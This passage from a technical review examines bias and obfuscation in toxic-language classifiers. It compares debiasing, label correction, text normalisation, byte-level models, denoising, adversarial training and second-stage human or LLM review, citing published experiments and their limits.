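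Zhou (2020), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested general debiasing methods on the Founta tweets for both lexical bias (swear words and identity terms) and bias against African American English. One approach, debiased training, trains the main classifier in combination with a simple model that predicts toxicity from the known bias alone, so that the classifier is less likely to learn that bias. The other filters the data, keeping only a third of the tweets, such as those hardest for a first model to classify.

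Filtering and debiased training both helped a little. Filtering gave better overall performance, while debiased training reduced lexical bias more. The later conference paper, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), reports that almost every method also reduced dialect bias, but that false flags on African American English tweets mostly fell only slightly. Keeping the hardest tweets helped most, and keeping the easiest ones was the only method that didn't help. On a separate dataset that included the writers' race, the methods generally failed to narrow the gap between how often the classifiers flagged Black and white users.

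Ramponi and Tonelli also found filtering unreliable. They kept only the third of the training posts on which a first model's predictions had fluctuated most. Averaged over the same twelve combinations as before, F1 fell from 64.0 to 62.8, and the classifier flagged 26.0% of harmless posts with identity terms, up from 23.6%. Filtering can remove easy examples that encourage a shortcut, but it does not correct labels, and the hard examples it keeps may well include wrongly labelled posts.

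Zhou therefore tried changing the labels, using GPT-3 to rewrite African American English tweets in a majority dialect. If a classifier judged the rewritten version of a tweet labeled toxic to be harmless, Zhou relabeled the original as harmless. Training on the corrected labels reduced dialect bias more than any of the debiasing methods, and was the only approach that showed some benefit on the tweets with information about race.

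Zhou presents this as a proof of concept. A rewriting model may soften a real insult while changing the dialect, so an abusive tweet gets a harmless label, and the classifier that judges the rewritten tweets can also make mistakes. Asking people who know the dialect to relabel the original tweets would avoid both problems but cost more. The result still supports checking the labels before changing the training method to compensate for them, at least where labellers may have misunderstood the writers.

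### Abuse that depends on the suppressed word

Whether suppressing a term hides abuse from a classifier depends on the rest of the comment. "Women are idiots" contains an insult, so a classifier can recognise the abuse without "women". "What did you expect from a woman?" is demeaning only because of its last word, and replacing that word with "Monday" makes it harmless. Under Eisenstein's standard, the label is sensitive to "woman" in this comment, although the word is spurious in most others.

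Removing a term from a classifier's input can prevent wrong flags, but it also causes the classifier to miss some hateful posts. In Kennedy and colleagues' test, it lowered recall by 6.7 points, or about 25 of the 372 hateful Gab posts. If these rates carried over to a site with 10,000 comments that mention the listed terms, 100 of them hateful, removing the terms would prevent about 1,190 wrong flags on harmless comments but miss about 7 more hateful ones. The real trade-off could be worse, because news articles differ from comments and recall may fall further among comments that contain the terms. The stronger sampling-and-occlusion penalty would prevent slightly more wrong flags, and it didn't lower recall in the experiment.

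Even with that penalty, Kennedy and colleagues' classifiers could not connect one sentence to the next, which is sometimes necessary to recognise abuse. The researchers give the example of a post that repeats an insult about several countries, attributes it to a politician and then says he was telling the truth.

A classifier that can no longer rely on its main feature may have few others to use. The 2021 version of Zhou's study tested classifiers on toxic tweets without overtly toxic words, and all of them did poorly. Debiased training generally improved on the original classifier in this test, while filtering was less effective. Developers evaluating any remedy should therefore measure more than the drop in false positives. They should also measure recall on abusive comments that contain the suppressed term and no other insult.

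### Words that nobody listed

A list covers only the terms someone thought to include. Kennedy and colleagues tested their penalty on articles chosen because they contained the listed terms, so the drop in false positives doesn't show whether the classifier improved on terms not on the list.

Their attribution scores offer some indirect evidence. Before the penalty, "nitrous" was among the 20 words with the highest average attribution to hate speech, perhaps because it shares a fragment with abusive words. Although it names no group, it fell 597 places after training with the penalty. But "stayed" rose 5,606 places and entered the top 20, as did "alive" and "ought". The researchers cite other new entries, such as "poisoned" and "blamed", as signs that the classifier had learned from context. "Stayed" has no obvious connection to hate, however, so the penalty may have replaced some spurious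 features with others. The scores come from one small test set, and changes in rank don't show how many comments the classifier labeled differently.

A direct test would leave some known spurious terms off the list, train with the penalty on the rest, and then measure how often the classifier wrongly flags comments containing the omitted terms. If wrong flags increased, the classifier would have shifted its reliance to other words.

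Limiting how much the whole model changes avoids this problem in principle, because the limit applies to every word. But Chew and colleagues tested it only with words they had planted, so its effect on a naturally occurring case such as "Canada" has not been measured. They also used the spurious score to search for unlisted terms in Civil Comments. Human annotators agreed that 5 of the top 10 words and 43% of the top 50 were spurious. A developer could use such a search to extend a list, but someone would have to check the results, since removing all 50 words would also remove some that matter.

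### Newer models

Most of these experiments used BERT or RoBERTa. Chew and colleagues also tried DeBERTaV3, a later model of similar size, on shopping reviews. With the same restriction on fine-tuning, models with better pretraining lost less accuracy when the planted clue stopped working, but restricting fine-tuning still helped all three models.

When the moderator is an LLM, the available remedies depend on whether it can be fine-tuned. Developers who fine-tune a model with downloadable weights can still rebalance the data, correct labels or penalise large changes to the parameters. Customers of a closed model can't do any of this unless the supplier offers fine-tuning, so they usually have to reword the policy in the prompt. They can check a new wording with an invariance test, using pairs such as "my gay neighbour" and "my tall neighbour". They should also test it on abusive comments,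 because a policy that makes the moderator more lenient towards every mention of a group could pass the invariance test and let more abuse through.

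## Defending against obfuscated text

A site that wants to catch "idiiot" can correct it to "idiot" before scoring the comment, use a classifier that depends less on exact spelling, or have a second reviewer check doubtful comments. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on alterations that their own programs produced. Le and colleagues found that people rarely write most of the spellings such programs generate, so good results in these tests may not carry over to a live site.

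### Turning altered text back into words

Normalisation converts altered text back towards standard spelling before the classifier scores it. For example, in the comment "You stupd i d i o o o o t, see page 100", the "o" in "You" could be a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like the Latin one.

| Step | Comment afterwards |
|---|---|
| Set links and numbers aside | You stupd i d i o o o o t, see page NUMBER |
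| Unify character codes | The same on screen, but with a Latin "o" in "You" |
| Repair spacing | You stupd idioooot, see page NUMBER |
| Collapse repeated letters | You stupd idiot, see page NUMBER |
| Restore likely words | You stupid idiot, see page NUMBER |
| Put links and numbers back | You stupid idiot, see page 100 |

The first step protects text that the later steps would damage. Otherwise, a rule that reads digits as letters could turn the page number into "loo", and changing a character in a link would break it. The order of the other steps also matters, because the four o's are adjacent only after the program removes the spaces.

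Each rule needs a limit. Replacing Cyrillic letters makes sense in a word that mixes two alphabets, but would turn a Russian comment into gibberish. Reducing every double letter to a single one would change "good" to "god", so programs usually shorten only longer runs. Kurita and colleagues, for example, shortened runs of more than three identical characters before classifying a comment. That turned "stupiiiiddddd" into "stupid" but left "iidiot" unchanged.

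Replacing unknown strings with likely words is the least certain step. The program looks for dictionary words that differ from the string by a letter or two, so it can correct "stupd" to "stupid". If the altered spelling is itself a word, such as "dub" for "dumb", a dictionary lookup finds nothing to correct.

### Two filters under test

In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) placed a normalisation filter in front of Perspective. They took 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website and used a program to generate 1,000 altered versions of each by changing characters in the insulting words. The filter searched each version for words from a list of toxic terms, allowing for look-alike characters, inserted punctuation and repeated letters. It then replaced each match with the standard spelling.

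Most of the original comments scored close to 1. Without the filter, the average score of the altered versions was below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments. With the filter, the average came within 0.03 of the original score for all but three comments, which fell short by 0.11, 0.11 and 0.15. In a harder test, the program altered nearly every character of the insulting words, and the average fell below 0.5 for 22 comments. The filter brought all but four back to within 0.03 of the original score, and the largest remaining gap was 0.26.

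The filter had a big advantage in these tests because the researchers built its word list from the same 24 comments, keeping the words that scored above 0.5. On a real site, an insult missing from the list would stay disguised.

They built a second filter for the opposite error, where Perspective gave high scores to comments such as "they are NOT idiots". The filter deletes the negated insult, which lowered one such comment's score from 86% to 25%. But the researchers chose which filter to use for each test, whereas a site would have to run both on every comment. A filter that deletes "not idiots" and ignores punctuation could also delete the insult from "Why not, idiots?"

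In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested normalisation on a Polish classifier that scores text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their filter replaces Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes, repairs spacing, collapses repeated letters and turns digits back into letters, while protecting links, email addresses and numbers. They altered 520 prompts in six ways. Nearly all the prompts are requests for help with something illegal, so the results concern harmful requests more than insults.

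The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. On unaltered prompts it was 0.496.

| Change to the prompts | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Letters repeated | 0.296 | 0.476 |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Heavy combination of changes | 0.343 | 0.426 |

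The filter completely undid the homoglyphs, each of which maps back to a single letter. It recovered about 70% of the loss for digits, but only a little more than half for the heavy combination. It did not try to restore accents, because removing them destroys information. In Polish, "sad" is an orchard and "sąd" is a court, so a program that finds "sad" can't tell from the spelling alone which one the writer meant.

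Górski and colleagues call their test a "partly closed loop" because the filter reverses changes they made themselves. They conclude that the filter works against the kinds of alteration they can generate, but do not claim that it works against writers who adapt to it. They also trained the classifier on examples with homoglyphs, digits and missing accents, which may be why two of these changes barely reduced its performance even without the filter.

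Macro F1 is also unstable here because the vulgarity category had only four positive examples in the researchers' main test split, so a few predictions can noticeably shift the average. And all 520 prompts are harmful, so the test can't measure how often the filter makes harmless text look harmful.

### Repairs that create insults

Normalisation rules also apply to names, codes and foreign words. The invented examples below use three filters. One strips accents, another reads digits as letters, and the third replaces a word with any insult that differs from it by at most two letters.

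| Harmless comment | After the filter |
|---|---|
| I grew up in Morón. | I grew up in Moron. |
| Please fill in form F001. | Please fill in form fool. |
| Mi idioma es el español. | Mi idiot es el español. |

Morón is a city in Argentina, and "idioma" is Spanish for "language". A classifier that gives "idiot" or "fool" a large weight could flag all three comments, although nobody insulted anyone.

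The code "F001" mixes letters and digits, as "idi0t" does, so a filter that protects only strings made entirely of digits would still rewrite it. Protecting every string that contains a digit would also leave the disguised insult unchanged. A Spanish dictionary would protect "idioma", but a site with readers from many countries would need many dictionaries. Each one would also add words that writers could use as disguises, because the filter would leave them unchanged.

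Even a low rate of wrong repairs can outweigh the benefit. Suppose 20 of a site's 10,000 comments contain a disguised insult, and the filter restores 18 of those insults. If it also creates an apparent insult in 0.5% of the other 9,980 comments, it would add about 50 wrong flags, and only about one in four of the additional flags would be right.

### Reading bytes instead of words

A site can use a classifier that processes text in smaller units, such as characters or bytes, instead of repairing the text. Misspellings degraded Gröndahl and colleagues' character-based detectors less than their word-based ones. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer that processes bytes and so needs no unknown token.

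Single bytes carry little meaning, so the model learns to combine them. At each position, it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and gives each block a score. For the first letter of "idiot", the blocks are "i", "id", "idi" and "idio". Suppose their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 1. The model converts these scores into weights that add up to 1 using

weight of block b = e^(score of b) / sum of e^(score) over all four blocks

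which gives 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20. It then adds up the blocks' internal representations using these weights, so "idi" counts most but the others still contribute. Finally, it averages neighbouring positions to halve the length of the sequence, and an ordinary transformer processes the result.

For "idiiot", the first three blocks at the first position are the same as for "idiot", and only "idio" changes to "idii". Blocks further along in the word change more. A subword tokeniser uses only one split, and a single extra letter can replace every piece. Training can also adjust the byte-level model's block scores, whereas a subword model's vocabulary normally stays fixed.

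Lees and colleagues tested the model on English comments from the Civil Comments dataset. They gave each letter a 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% chance of being replaced with a readable substitute. Even at the 10% rate, a five-letter word such as "idiot" has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of staying intact, and this falls to 17% at the 30% rate and 3% at the 50% rate. A real writer would more likely alter one or two insults and leave the rest of the comment unchanged.

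The researchers compared the new byte-level model with the existing Perspective model and two subword models, without training any of them further on altered text. All four had similar AUCs on unaltered comments and got worse as the rate of alteration rose, but the byte-level model did best at every rate above zero. The researchers altered harmless comments as well as toxic ones, so a model that treated every odd spelling as abuse would not have done well.

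Reading bytes therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it. When Lees and colleagues trained the byte-level model further on comments altered at the 30% rate, its AUC returned to 0.860, its level on ordinary text. The smaller of their two standard multilingual subword models reached 0.845 after the same training, still 0.021 below its level on ordinary text. The substitutes apparently came from the same list in training and testing, so this experiment doesn't show how either model would handle new ones.

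The test also doesn't reflect what most Perspective users got at the time. In December 2021, Jigsaw launched a larger version of the model for ten newly added languages, but English comments still went to the older system. Jigsaw planned to move the other languages over later.

### Using the sentence to recover a word

"Duck" can be a bird or a disguised swear word, and its spelling doesn't show which. Kurita and colleagues built a denoising model that uses the surrounding words to distinguish such meanings. They took ordinary text, altered 70% of the words and hid 10% entirely. The model then had to predict each original word from any remaining letters and the rest of the sentence. In "the duck is swimming", the last word indicates that "duck" means the bird.

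The toxicity classifier receives the denoising model's internal representation of each word, combined with a standard one from another model, rather than a corrected comment. When the denoising model's prediction is uncertain, its representation can reflect more than one possible reading, whereas a normalisation filter must output a single spelling. The disadvantage is that there is no repaired text for a moderator to check when something goes wrong.

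The gain over BERT was modest. After the researchers altered the letters of toxic words, the classifier with denoising caught 64% of the toxic Wikipedia comments, and BERT caught 61%. On tweets, the figures were 35% and 31%. When the researchers added harmless words instead, BERT did better on Wikipedia comments, catching 88% compared with the other classifier's 81%.

The denoising model was trained on the same kinds of alteration used in the test. Kurita and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the number of ways to alter a word and keep it readable is limited. They also point out that the model doesn't need to be told which words a writer will disguise. This is an advantage over the 2018 filter, which needed a list.

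### Training on altered comments

Adversarial training adds altered comments to the training data with their correct labels. If "idiiot" appears in enough comments marked as toxic, the classifier can learn that its fragments indicate abuse. Gröndahl and colleagues found that adversarial training helped but did not fully protect their detectors.

Kurita and colleagues tested BERT, their denoising classifier and an ensemble that averages the two models' scores. The table gives results for Wikipedia comments with both altered letters and added harmless words. The precision figures are calculated from the published recall and F1.

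| Classifier | Training | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.901 |
| BERT | Adversarial | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.940 |
| Denoising | Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.918 |
| Denoising | Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.932 |
| Ensemble | Ordinary | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.921 |
| Ensemble | Adversarial | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.942 |

After adversarial training, BERT caught far more of the altered toxic comments, though still fewer than the 91% it had caught when they were spelled normally. Its AUC also rose, so it had become better at separating toxic from harmless comments, not just more likely to flag any comment.

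With ordinary training, the ensemble has a recall of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for either model alone, but its precision is about 10 points lower and its AUC barely exceeds that of the denoising classifier. Much of the recall gain could therefore come from a threshold that flags more comments, rather than from better separation of toxic and harmless comments. Kurita and colleagues recommend ensembles as a simple and cheap way to combine the models' strengths, but a site would have to run both models on every comment.

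Adversarial training also lowered BERT's recall on unaltered Wikipedia comments from 0.914 to 0.904 and its precision from 0.55 to 0.51. Since most comments on a site have no disguised words, a small loss on them can matter more than a large gain on altered ones.

These tests used the same kinds of alteration as the training. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, also tested a classifier against a method it had not trained on. Their program, ToxicTrap, makes small changes to a toxic text, such as altering characters or substituting synonyms, until the classifier labels it harmless. After adversarial training, they ran ToxicTrap on the classifier again to look for new weaknesses.

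| Test of ToxicTrap | Texts that got past the classifier |
|---|---|
| Davidson tweets, ordinary training | 72% |
| Davidson tweets, trained on ToxicTrap changes | 11% |
| Davidson tweets, trained on five other methods | 6% |
| Jigsaw comments, ordinary training | 99% |
| Jigsaw comments, trained on ToxicTrap changes | 60% |

The 6% is striking because ToxicTrap was new to that classifier. The program scored each tweet about 78 times on average, and few human writers would be that persistent. But ToxicTrap's changes were not entirely new, since the five other methods, between them, also inserted, deleted and swapped characters, used look-alikes and replaced words with synonyms. The result shows that training on several programs can protect against another that combines similar changes, but not how the classifier would handle a kind of change that none of them made.

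Training on five methods also lowered recall on unaltered tweets from 0.71 to 0.64, averaged over the three classes. Training on ToxicTrap alone didn't cause this drop, and Bespalov and colleagues recommend it as the default. On the much larger Jigsaw dataset, however, 60% of the texts still got past a classifier trained on ToxicTrap's own changes, and 72% got past a version that predicted several kinds of toxicity. The strong result on tweets therefore doesn't show that adversarial training works in general.

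Some of the altered texts may also have the wrong label. In one example, the program changed a swear word to "lousy" in a tweet complaining about a concert tour. Adversarial training would still label the tweet offensive, although many people would consider "lousy" acceptable. Enough examples like this could turn "lousy" into a spurious feature, and the classifier would then flag ordinary criticism. People should check altered examples before using them for training, just as they should before using them in a test.

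### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what they cover and in what a site has to do when writers find a new disguise.

| Method | Changes it can handle | Risk for harmless comments | Other languages | After a new disguise appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Those that match a rule | Wrong repairs | New rules and dictionaries | Add a rule |
| Byte-level model | Any characters, if it has learned what they mean | Odd spellings that resemble insults | One model can cover many | Retrain |
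| Denoising | Changes like those it practised on | Wrong guesses from context | Training text for each | Retrain both models |
| Adversarial training | Changes like the training examples | More wrong flags on ordinary text | Altered examples for each | Add examples and retrain |

Normalisation is the quickest defence to update, since a developer can add a rule without changing the classifier. It is also the easiest to inspect, because the site can store the repaired text. But each rule covers only changes that someone anticipated, so a writer who sees the result of each attempt can keep trying changes until they find one that the rules don't cover.

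Normalisation also makes every comment take longer to score. The 2018 filter nearly doubled scoring time, though this included delays from calling two separate web services. Adversarial training makes training longer but does not slow scoring.

Byte-level models have longer inputs, which slows a transformer down. Lees and colleagues recovered much of the lost speed. Combining bytes into blocks raised training speed from 18 steps per second, for a standard byte-level model, to 27, and removing a part of the network that classification doesn't need raised it to 33. In a load test, their smaller model handled 1,000 requests per second on one specialised chip, with a median delay of 45 milliseconds.

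That model also has the strongest evidence of working across languages. On unaltered comments in 12 languages, its average AUC was 0.910, compared with 0.840 for a BERT model that Jigsaw trained on comments. In English, the BERT model was slightly better, at 0.982 against 0.977. The researchers tested altered letters only in English, so these results are not evidence that the first model resists disguised text equally well in Korean or Arabic.

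None of these methods deals with abuse that needs no insulting word, such as Kang and colleagues' remark about the busy keyboard.

### Sending doubtful comments to a second reviewer

A site can use a fast classifier for most comments and send the doubtful ones to an LLM moderator or a person, but it is hard to decide which ones are doubtful. After the respelling, the invented classifier gave "You naïve idiots" a score of 0.12, which looks safe. A site that reviews only scores between 0.4 and 0.8 would miss this comment.

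One defence is to score each comment before and after normalisation and review those whose scores differ greatly.

| Comment | Score as written | Score after normalisation | Sent for review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You naïve idiots, with the insult respelled | 0.12 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Please fill in form F001. | 0.08 | 0.71 | Yes |
| A sarcastic remark without an insult | 0.08 | 0.08 | No |

This makes wrong repairs less harmful, because the reviewer can read the original comment and see that F001 is a form. It doesn't help with the sarcastic remark or with any disguise the filter can't undo.

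Reviewers also can't catch comments that they aren't sent. Suppose a site gets 100 disguised insults and the double scoring sends 60 of them to human reviewers. Carton and colleagues' crowd workers called 27.6% of toxic comments harmless when they had no highlights to help them. At that rate, reviewers would catch about 43 of the 60, and about 57 of the 100 would get through. Trained moderators might do better than those workers, who judged a set with many difficult comments.

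An LLM moderator used as a second reviewer may not be more accurate. Górski and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Gen, a small language model that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. It caught 98.5% of their 520 harmful prompts. On 23,539 posts from a Polish moderation dataset, it reached an F1 of only 0.263 when "controversial" counted as safe, and it wrongly flagged 7.8% of the harmless posts. Counting "controversial" as unsafe raised F1 to 0.623, but the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged rose to 46.8%.

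They also cite an earlier test on real user traffic in which only 11.4% of the same model's flags were correct, compared with 77.7% for a dedicated Polish classifier. A model of this size is a poor guide to what larger ones can do, but Kang and colleagues' 2026 test included much larger models, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each missed more than two thirds of the indirect, altered Chinese texts. Sites should therefore test an LLM moderator on their own comments, in ordinary and altered spelling, before relying on it.

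It would also have to repeat the test when the supplier replaces the model. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, one user found that Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for their community and was told to try a newer version. This is only one anecdote, but a newer version may respond differently to both disguised insults and harmless codes.

Public evidence on the cost of a second review is much thinner than the evidence on accuracy, though the basic calculation is simple:

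average cost per comment = cost of the first stage + share reviewed × cost of one review

With invented prices, if the classifier costs 1 unit per comment, a language model costs 100, and the site sends 5% of comments to the language model for review, the average cost per comment is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units. Running the classifier twice on every comment raises the average to 7 units, still far below the 100 units for sending every comment to the language model. The saving shrinks if the filter makes many wrong repairs. If half of the comments needed a review, the average would rise to 52 units.

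The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. In Carton and colleagues' study, workers took about 10 seconds per comment without help. At that speed, reviewing 500 of 10,000 comments takes almost an hour and a half, while reviewing all of them takes about 28 hours. In a press release, Jigsaw (2021) said that Perspective had reduced the need for human moderation by 60% at Cofina, a Portuguese media company. This is the supplier's own claim, and it doesn't show how many abusive comments got through.

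The same release describes how the gaming platform FACEIT used Perspective's scores to warn or ban users, who could appeal to a human moderator. Appeals can correct a filter that mistakes "F001" for an insult, but not one that misses a disguised insult, because the writer has no reason to appeal. Readers can report such comments, but some will not.

A site can also check a random sample of the comments it has passed. If 20 in every 10,000 contain a disguised insult, a sample of 500 will contain one on average, and a person who spends 10 seconds on each comment will need almost an hour and a half to check the whole sample.
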